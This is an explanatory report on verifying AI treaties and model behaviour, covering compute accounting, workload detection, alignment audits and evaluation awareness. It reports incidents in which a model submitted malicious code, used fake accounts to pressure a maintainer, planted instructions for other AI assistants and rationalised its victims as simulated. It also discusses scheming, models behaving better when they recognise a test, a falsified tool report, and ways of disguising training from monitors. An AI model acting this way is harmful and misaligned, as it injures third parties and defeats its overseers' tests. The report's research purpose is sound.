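Repeating a whole declared training run to check it would take a Verifier about as much compute as the original, and the results would not match even if the developer was honest. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs of the same procedure end with different, equally valid parameters if they start from different random values. Short segments of a run can be compared more reliably, because a few training steps from a fixed starting state and a fixed sequence of data give the same result each time, apart from small rounding differences.

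A check built on this works as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's parameters, and gives the Verifier a hash of each. The hash commits the developer to the checkpoint without revealing it.
2. Afterwards, the Verifier picks segments between neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. The developer supplies the starting checkpoint, data and code for each chosen segment, inside a facility that both sides have secured.
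4. Trusted computers re-run the segment and compare the result with the next checkpoint, allowing for rounding.

The developer doesn't know in advance which segments the Verifier will choose. If a fraction p of the segments is false and the Verifier samples k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of segments are false and the Verifier samples 300, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The length of the run hardly affects this chance. Checking 300 samples would take about 1% of the original computation in a run of 30,000 segments, and a smaller share in a longer run. Rarer falsehoods require more samples. If only 0.1% of segments are false, 300 samples find one 26% of the time, and the Verifier needs about 3,000 to get back to 95%. Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula for their hashes, where 3,200 random challenges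 detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% probability.

The formula assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. Baker and colleagues require that the declared record be reproducible and that nobody could feasibly produce such a record without doing the declared training. Re-running tests only reproducibility. For the second requirement, they propose extra conditions, such as making the starting values and the order of the data verifiably random. They acknowledge that researchers have done only limited testing of these defences and that someone may find new attacks. A random data order is also incompatible with training in which the model generates its own data as it learns.

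Experiments in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) suggest that checking a training run could add only modest overhead. Liu and Sharma built a system that records a fingerprint of the model at every update and replays occasional steps. They designed it to address unreliable machine-learning papers rather than to verify treaties. It worked on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, adding at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory for the largest. Frontier models are far bigger. The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter one protected program, and this assumption is much less safe for a government than for an academic researcher.

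Even a perfect replay confirms only that the declared run took place. The developer could have carried out another run in secret.

### A compute account

The Verifier can look for a second run by comparing all the computation the chips could have done with all the computation the developer has declared, much as an auditor compares a firm's income with its spending.

Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed in useful work, a figure known as utilisation. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is

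10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

Now suppose the developer has declared 2.5 × 10^25 operations and the Verifier has confirmed them by re-running samples. About 0.6 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the total, remain unexplained. This is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't yet prove cheating. Some chips may have broken down, or engineers may have abandoned a few experiments without declaring them. The Verifier may also have guessed utilisation too high. If it was really 32%, no operations are unaccounted for.

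Utilisation is the least certain number in the account. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the programmers' skill. If the Verifier in the example knows it only to within five percentage points, the total lies between 2.7 and 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A secret run of 10^24 operations would be about 3% of the total, too small to distinguish from measurement error. Some proposed rules would require detecting runs of about this size. The strictest of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would prohibit training above 10^24 operations.

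Large lies are much easier to catch. The company under the invented rule declared a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, which on the same assumptions would occupy about 96,000 chips for 90 days. If it had claimed 9 × 10^25 to escape the rule, it would have had to explain the other 70% of the chips' work.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to account for computation. The Verifier can count chip-hours and assume that the declared work ran efficiently, estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, or compare power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

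The chip-hour method shows the trade-off best. The data centre above has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and at 40% utilisation the declared work accounts for 17.4 million of them. A cautious Verifier might assume 50% utilisation, so that a very efficient developer can't hide spare hours. The same work then accounts for only 13.9 million, and the unexplained share rises from a fifth to more than a third, even if the developer is honest and its code is just slow. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers reach the assumed efficiency. They recognise that this amounts to technology transfer, which could be awkward between rivals.

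### What tests in 2026 found

Two research teams tested whether an outsider can tell from a chip's physical behaviour what kind of work it is doing, mainly whether it is training a model or running a finished one, which is called inference. The distinction matters for any agreement that restricts training but lets companies keep serving their customers.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from readings Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, it separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training as other work and improved the classifier in response. Against kinds of disguise new to the classifier, its average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2%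 when they included evaders who had studied it. Five of the 20 families of disguise brought accuracy below 90%, and on the hardest cases it was between 43% and 87%.

False alarms may be as troublesome as missed training runs. The detector flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, all doing inference, that rate would produce roughly 300 false alarms per round of checks. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator can adjust the threshold, but fewer false alarms would mean more misses.

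Their readings also pass through software that the chip's operator controls. If the operator is the suspect, a hardware-enabled mechanism must protect the readings from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this dependence by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen. Of the four disguises they tried, the improved classifier caught three at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48–88% of the time. After they added a rule aimed at the fourth, detection rose to at least 98%. This is encouraging, but because the rule was written for a known disguise, the result is weaker evidence that the method would catch a new one.

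The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an evader who escaped detection would still lose a good part of the advantage. However, Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and their probe requires physical access and probably a permanent presence on site.

Both experiments address only whether a chip is training something, not what it is training or whether the developer declared it. Baker and colleagues therefore class this kind of detection as a supplement to the six layers.

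### Data centres that nobody declared

All of these methods need access to the chips, or at least knowledge of where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well outsiders could find undeclared chips. Without deliberate concealment, most sites are detectable if they hold at least about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which together draw about 10 megawatts. In one study they cite, a classifier using satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. The smaller a site is, the more it resembles an ordinary commercial building.

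Sales records and company documents help fill the gap. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Finding the building that houses a chip is harder than finding its owner. Epoch AI located facilities for only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

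Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips when someone is actively hiding them, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so by the earlier arithmetic a hidden site with 100,000 such chips could complete about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, about three times the invented rule's limit. They describe their 10,000-chip figure as the result of a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

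Chips that haven't been made yet should be easier to track. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, the Verifier has to search only for chips sold before the agreement began.

### What is verifiable today, and after five years of work

Harack and colleagues start from agreements instead of methods. They make four pessimistic assumptions, so that their conclusions will survive bad news:

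- Developers will be able to spread the training of large models over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may need to apply detailed rules even to that secret work.

On these assumptions, they judge how verifiable several kinds of agreement were in mid-2025 and could become after five years of serious effort.

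| Kind of agreement | Example | In 2025 | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Working together towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
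| Regulate data centres | Rules on the computations they run | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Rules on how weapons use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" are that a state sharing knowledge or chips must be willing to risk the recipient misusing them. The table supports Harack and colleagues' summary that many agreements could be verifiable today, but the agreements with a "yes" for 2025 are about sharing and cooperation, and none restricts what a developer may train or deploy. The invented rule would fall under the regulation of data centres, which they considered unverifiable in 2025.

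Harack and colleagues describe a two-part method for verifying computations in data centres. Equipment in each data centre would produce cryptographic commitments, such as hashes, to the data and code used. The Prover would then reveal the actual data inside a neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured together, where agreed programs would check it and release only the verdict. The commitments could come from the confidential-computing features of existing chips or from new network hardware. They believe that engineers might design, build and deploy the network hardware in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to spread.

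The forecast makes pessimistic assumptions about technology, but it optimistically assumes that states will make the effort. Harack and colleagues write that without political will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable. Several of the parts also still need research, including a realistic plan for the neutral data centre. If their assumption about distributed training proves right, the rules will also have to cover small data centres, which Koopmanschap and Barten found hardest to detect. The "yes" from Harack and colleagues therefore seems more reliable for checking computations in known data centres than for checking a promise that no others exist.

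### The limits of watching compute

Small-scale use mostly escapes these checks. Baker and colleagues set their lower limit at thousands of chips, partly because a lower one would require monitoring small firms and perhaps home computers. They suggest that this gap could be seen as a protection against government overreach, but concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run on a small scale. Training such a model takes a large cluster, but a much smaller cluster can run it afterwards.

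Better algorithms cause a related problem. Each year a given capability takes less compute to reach, so any fixed compute threshold will let through increasingly capable models. The usual reply is that verification was meant to control a given capability only temporarily. Baker and colleagues see its role as overseeing the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities are available to everyone. Governments that needed more time could restrict chip production, at considerable cost. This reply is reasonable for dangers such as cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same technology. It is less convincing for loss of control, because it isn't obvious how a society would prepare to defend itself against a misaligned model that anyone can train.

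Finding the largest data centres is no longer enough if developers can spread training over many small sites. Baker and colleagues reply that chip tracking and whistleblower programmes work wherever the chips are, and that a scattered project would probably need more accomplices. MIRI suggests designing chips that can run models but not train them. Neither answer helps much with chips that are already missing from the records.

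Secrecy limits what states will agree to. A full declaration would include the model's parameters, training data and code, which are a company's most valuable property and perhaps a state's. Supporters of verification propose the confidential methods described above, which would give the Verifier little more than a pass or a fail. Those methods are only as good as the security of the hardware, which is what Baker and colleagues are most cautious about.

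A system that can monitor activity in every large data centre also gives power to whoever runs it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes verification mechanisms but warns that others could use them for harm. Baker and colleagues would restrict monitoring to large clusters and require several parties to approve any use of a tool that can switch chips off. They say better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but decline to recommend developing them because they could be abused. Requiring approval from several parties should protect states from one another, but it offers less protection to a company or citizen whose own government is one of those parties, particularly if the other governments have no reason to object.

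## How can anyone check what a model is disposed to do?

Records of chips and training runs can show that a developer trained the model it declared, but they contain almost nothing about how that model will behave. To find that out, researchers have to study the model itself, by testing its behaviour, auditing it for hidden aims, examining its internal workings, or trying to prove that it will stay within some limit. Most of the evidence so far comes from behavioural tests, and researchers use the other methods largely to make up for those tests' weaknesses.

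The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers testing for misalignment a much harder scientific problem than testing capabilities. The tester has to work out what the model will do whenever it has an opportunity to misbehave, including opportunities nobody thought to include in a test.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers give a model 10,000 tasks in which it could deceive someone, and it never does. The 95% upper bound for red-line tests, about 3/n, applies here too. It is the true rate p at which the chance of seeing no deception in n independent trials falls to 5%:

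(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 trials, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If the model handles ten million tasks a day, a perfect score is still consistent with up to 3,000 deceptions a day. To bring the bound down to one a day, testers would need about 30 million trials without a deception, as many tasks as the model handles in three days.

How much 3,000 failures matter depends on what they are. A retailer could probably tolerate that many wrong answers about delivery times. An AI company that uses the model to write its security software might not be able to tolerate even one successful act of sabotage.

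It is also hard to make test results independent of one another. Ten thousand variations on 50 scenarios are much weaker evidence than 10,000 unrelated tasks. If the developer retrains the model after each failure and then repeats the same tasks, a final run without failures may show only that the model has learned those tasks.

Even an independent sample covers only the kind of situation it came from. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the developer's report on a new model) describes a pilot in which the model worked on a simulated desktop computer instead of in a text conversation. Some kinds of misuse appeared there that were absent or much rarer in text, so even a long run of text conversations without misuse would not have predicted them. In one case, the model used a spreadsheet to write detailed instructions for producing mustard gas.

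### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, can make test results a poor guide to real use. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the 10,000 tasks as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 trials provide information about real use, so the bound rises to about 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 deceptions a day. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no bound. Testers can't tell these cases apart from the score, which is perfect in each.

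Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the gap as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D is the rate in ordinary use. In their example, a test finds scheming (covertly pursuing aims while hiding them from overseers) in 5% of cases, and the safety limit is 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use, then P_D = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The model passes the test and exceeds the limit by a factor of 2.5.

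They also prove that an average score can't reveal the gap. One model might always show a behaviour in tests and never in use, while another shows it half the time in both. Both models average 50% over an equal mix of the two contexts. To measure the gap, testers have to present the same task in both contexts and compare the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes impossible, because some tasks exist only as tests.

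In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained models to reason about a set of principles against covert action before they act. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the trained models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, and rarer when they introduced it. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that part of the improvement may therefore come from awareness of the test instead of better alignment. How much of the improvement would carry over to real use is unknown.

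Apollo had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to a summary in Anthropic's system card, which Apollo helped to write, preliminary testing found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it judged that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. According to the summary, the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

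UK AISI tested an early version of the same model for three working days, looking for attempts to sabotage AI safety research, and found none. It also measured evaluation awareness in several ways, and the results moved in opposite directions:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations, when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |
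| Recognises a single conversation as a test, when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested much less often than the older models but was better at recognizing tests. A tester who only counted the mentions would have concluded that models were becoming less aware of tests. UK AISI warned that the model might sabotage research only very rarely, or only when highly confident that it would not be caught. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four frontier models, but the same caution applies to that result.

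Researchers are getting better at measuring whether models are aware of being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures both how well a model spots tests and how easy each test is to spot, so that testers can replace the most obvious ones. It is harder to measure how this awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic's tools found internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without an estimate, readers can't correct the audit scores for test awareness.

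### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

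In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

During the run, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the UK researchers did not yet know when the model understood that its actions were real. The answer affects the remedy, because if the model had mistaken a real person for a simulated one, clearer information might have stopped it.

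Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task. A simulator with no internet connection responded to every action, so the replays put nobody at risk.

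With about four edits, Mythos 5 stated more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task instead, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, and operators would normally put such an instruction in the model's prompt instead of a summary. The result is still disturbing because the instruction was explicit.

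Better information was therefore not enough to stop the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's stated reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. They listed 15 clearly invalid kinds of justification, and all the ones they observed supported the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive is finishing the task, but they lack the information about Mythos 5's training that would confirm it.

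The gap between a model's answers and its actions affects any test that relies on questioning the model. Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. A questionnaire about ethics would have been much more reassuring than the replay.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and tested eight models in them to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of samples. The figure was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

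These rates could overstate or understate the danger. A model that realises its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% rate is hard to interpret. A model may also behave well because it realises that the exercise is a test of its alignment. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the fall from 60% to almost nothing reflects better alignment or better detection of tests.

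XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on this point. They agree on much of the rest, and Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe.

Anthropic had already examined four other incidents. In a September 2026 assessment, it describes how Claude models broke into outside systems during exercises that a contractor had mistakenly connected to the internet. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic replayed that incident with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In simulated versions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared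 with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes the improvement to changes in training, and found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. This is evidence for Anthropic's side of the disagreement, although a model might recognise that evaluation as a test too.

After the fourth incident came to light, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. In UK AISI's exercise, the rate of unsanctioned action was nine in 43, or 21%. The two counts use different thresholds of severity, but most of the difference surely arises because the model had no internet access or no reason to attack anyone in nearly all of the 481 million transcripts. A low overall rate of misbehaviour is therefore poor evidence about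 a model's disposition in the few situations where it has both the means and a reason to misbehave.

### Searching for hidden aims

Testers running an ordinary evaluation measure a behaviour they have already chosen, while investigators running an alignment audit look for hidden or unintended behaviours without knowing in advance what they are. To test whether audits work, researchers plant an aim in a model and see whether someone else can discover it.

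Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the first prominent trial of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three teams found the aim by examining the model's internals, training data and behaviour. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

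Measuring how often audits succeed requires more than one model with one aim. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models in two ways not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

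With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The tool reached 86.6% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but most of its advantage disappeared on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger training against confession.

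These figures come from a test that favoured the auditor in some ways. The auditor knew that a hidden behaviour existed and had ten guesses. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that has none. But Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model, and a stronger auditor might do better. Nobody knows whether an aim that arose by itself in training would be easier or harder to find than a planted one.

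The choice of scenarios also greatly affects what an audit finds. When the auditor could read transcripts from Petri, a tool that runs staged conversations with a model, it found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using ordinary conversation. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using ordinary conversation. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve high-stakes sabotage, so they rarely give a model much reason to talk about animals.

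Anthropic had the same difficulty outside the laboratory. It writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as that in the 2026 incidents. Its auditors had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. They have since added one. An audit can find an aim that nobody specified in advance, but only if the auditor happens to create a situation in which the model's behavior reveals it, or has some way of finding it without one.

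### Reading the model's internal workings

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. If they could find the mechanism behind a behaviour, they might be able to predict what the model would do in situations where they had never tested it.

The simplest tool is a probe. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used one to look for evaluation awareness in six openly available models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025), in which one version told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the activations gives a direction, v. For any new prompt with activation a, the score is

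s = a · v

and a low score means that the model represents the prompt more like a test. In each of the six models, at the best layer, the score ranked a random test prompt and a random ordinary prompt in the right order more than 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers did, with a correlation below 0.19 in every case. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "test" side, three of the four models they tried this on became more likely to mention being tested, so the direction has some causal influence on what a model writes. Someone reading only the answers would have missed most of what the probe picked up, but the probe can be wrong nearly 30% of the time, so it is not reliable enough to judge a single conversation.

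Evidence from inside a model can also show which tests are unrealistic. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding. Anthropic found the same signs in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to take part.

More detailed methods trace how a model produced a particular answer. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a tool that returned a wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491. The model falsely reported that the tool had returned 491. When Anthropic's researchers traced the computation, they found that the model had calculated 491 before using the tool, and that this earlier answer had overridden the tool's. The false report therefore seems to have begun as something like a slip. But just after the model wrote the number, patterns of activity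 associated with deception appeared, which suggests that the model then represented the report as misleading. The researchers could not have distinguished these two stages from the model's behaviour alone.

Even this unusually clear case has limits. Some of the evidence came from a tool that describes activations in words and is itself a modified copy of Opus 4.6. The analysis also covers only one kind of false report, and Anthropic had no evidence on whether its findings extend to other forms of deception. Failing to find a pattern associated with deception is much weaker evidence of honesty than finding one is of deception, because the tools may not capture everything the model represents.

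In direct comparisons, access to a model's internals has given auditors only limited help. On the *AuditBench* models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or altered the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations, they made almost no difference. One method, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that an auditor may use a tool too little or be unable to separate its useful output from noise.

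Interpretability also played only a supporting role in Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents. In July, the company concluded from the model's written reasoning that the model believed its targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on the model's own statements. Evidence from the model's internals "weakly suggested" that some of those statements did not match its internal state. The replays, in which researchers changed the evidence and watched what the model did, provided much stronger support.

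### Proofs about AI systems

All the methods so far work from samples or clues. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious framework with three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of an unacceptable outcome.

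Suppose, for example, that an AI system decides how much of a drug a medical pump delivers. The world model describes how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and the specification sets a maximum concentration in the blood. The verifier has to prove that no sequence of decisions by the system can raise the concentration above that maximum. If the proof succeeds, it covers every situation in the world model, including ones that nobody tested. If the world model omits something, such as a patient's failing kidneys, the proof is still valid but the patient may come to harm.

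Honesty is much harder to verify this way, because someone would have to define deception precisely enough for a computer to check and then model the beliefs of the people who talk to the system. A quantitative bound would need the same definition and model, and would be only as reliable as the weaker of the two.

Britain's research funding agency ARIA backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Yet in Casper and Mindermann's 2026 survey of the field, the realistic targets for proof were still AI-written code and the software around a model. Mathematicians can also prove some properties of neural networks directly, but *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) describes such work as promising only for specific, bounded problems.

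Proofs about a system's output may be more useful for now. If an AI system writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, a small, trusted checker can confirm the proof. The system doesn't have to be honest, because a false proof fails the check. This could make an untrustworthy model safe to use for some tasks, but it doesn't show what the model is disposed to do, and it doesn't work for advice, negotiation or anything else without a precise specification.

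### Do impossibility theorems rule verification out?

Some theorists argue that no method can succeed in general. Yao presents several such results, including that checking whether a sufficiently expressive system's error rate is below a given threshold is coNP-complete, a classification of how hard a problem is for computers. One input that leads to harm is enough to prove a system unsafe, but proving it safe may require ruling out harm on every possible input. If a system takes 300 yes-or-no values as input, there are 2^300 possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

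Yao argues that safe systems are rare. With m yes-or-no inputs there are 2^m possible situations, so a system that gives a yes-or-no response to each can behave in 2^(2^m) ways. At most 1 in 2^(2^m) of these would be safe, which is 1 in 256 for three inputs and less than 1 in 10^300 for ten. A further theorem states that no finite set of alignment techniques works for every system.

Yao combines these results with a point from risk analysis. The more deaths an accident could cause, the less often society will tolerate it, which risk analysts write as

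F × N^α ≤ k

where F is the frequency of the accident, N is the number of deaths, and k and α are constants, with α at least 1. As AI becomes more capable and its possible harm grows, the tolerable error rate falls towards zero while the cost of checking rises. Yao concludes that developers must limit what their systems can do, accept risks that they can't verify, or find an approach to safety that doesn't depend on verification.

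The first theorem shows that no known method is fast for every possible system, but a particular system may be much easier to check. Engineers routinely verify parts of computer chips, even though the general problem behind that work is also coNP-complete. A developer can also choose to build a system that is easy to check, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. This is a mild version of Yao's first option.

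The argument from rarity is weaker. It depends on every possible system being equally likely, but training does not pick systems at random. Programs that multiply correctly are also a tiny fraction of all possible programs, yet people write them routinely. The argument from society's falling tolerance is about what happens as capability grows without limit, so it doesn't settle how much verification the models of the next few years will need.

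The theorems are still a good reason to distrust any treaty that assumes one test can certify every model. Hard cases also matter more when someone has a motive to create them. A developer might, for example, hide a harmful behaviour behind one rare input that random testing would almost never find. *AuditBench* offers some evidence of this in ordinary models, since those trained more strongly against confessing were harder to audit. The theorems settle very little about a model whose developers want others to be able to understand it. Whether anyone can check such a model depends on how well the available methods work on it.

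### What is a clean result worth?

The evidence can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim. If the audit would find such an aim with probability d and never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result the chance is

0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

The chance falls from 10% to about 4.5% with the 58% success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, and to 1.5% with the 86.6% rate for the easiest models. If the model conceals well enough that the audit would catch it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 9%. A clean audit should therefore make people noticeably less worried if the method has a good record, but hardly at all if the model can tell it is being tested. In its decision about Opus 4.6, Apollo judged that its own tests were close to the second case.

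Several methods together can do better, provided they fail for different reasons. For example, a probe may still detect internal activity in a model that recognises a staged test. But a second behavioural test adds little if the model recognises both.

Test results that show misbehaviour are easier to trust than results that show none. If a model attacks someone in a test, the test shows that it will do so in at least some circumstances. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that such limited claims hold even if the model recognises that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated, since Mythos 5 also said that real people were simulated.

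Tests also seem to be reasonably good at comparing models. Mythos 5 did worst in UK AISI's 100 scenarios and in Anthropic's separate replications, and it was also behind the most serious of the real incidents. But researchers designed those tests after the incidents to resemble them, so the results show that testers can measure such a tendency once they know what to look for. Anthropic did not yet know what to look for when it ran its audits before release, and those audits missed the tendency.

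## What must be known about the developer before a model's test result can be trusted?

A developer usually publishes a test result as a number, such as four deceptive answers in 1,000. Before relying on that number, an outsider needs to know what the developer tested and how it produced the score. Even with a perfect test, the developer may have tested different weights (the model's parameters) from the ones its customers use, or the same weights with different settings and safeguards. It may also have trained the model on the test questions, or run the test many times and published the best score.

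Selective reporting has a large effect on test results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the top scorer. Suppose a model's true rate of deception is 1.5%, above the invented rule's limit of 1%. It would still pass by luck about 12% of the time, giving ten or fewer deceptive answers in 1,000. If a developer tested 27 such versions, there is about a 97% chance that at least one would pass.

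Test questions also often leak into training data. Trask and colleagues cite strong evidence that this happened with roughly half of 31 models, and other work showing that leaks inflate scores more in larger models.

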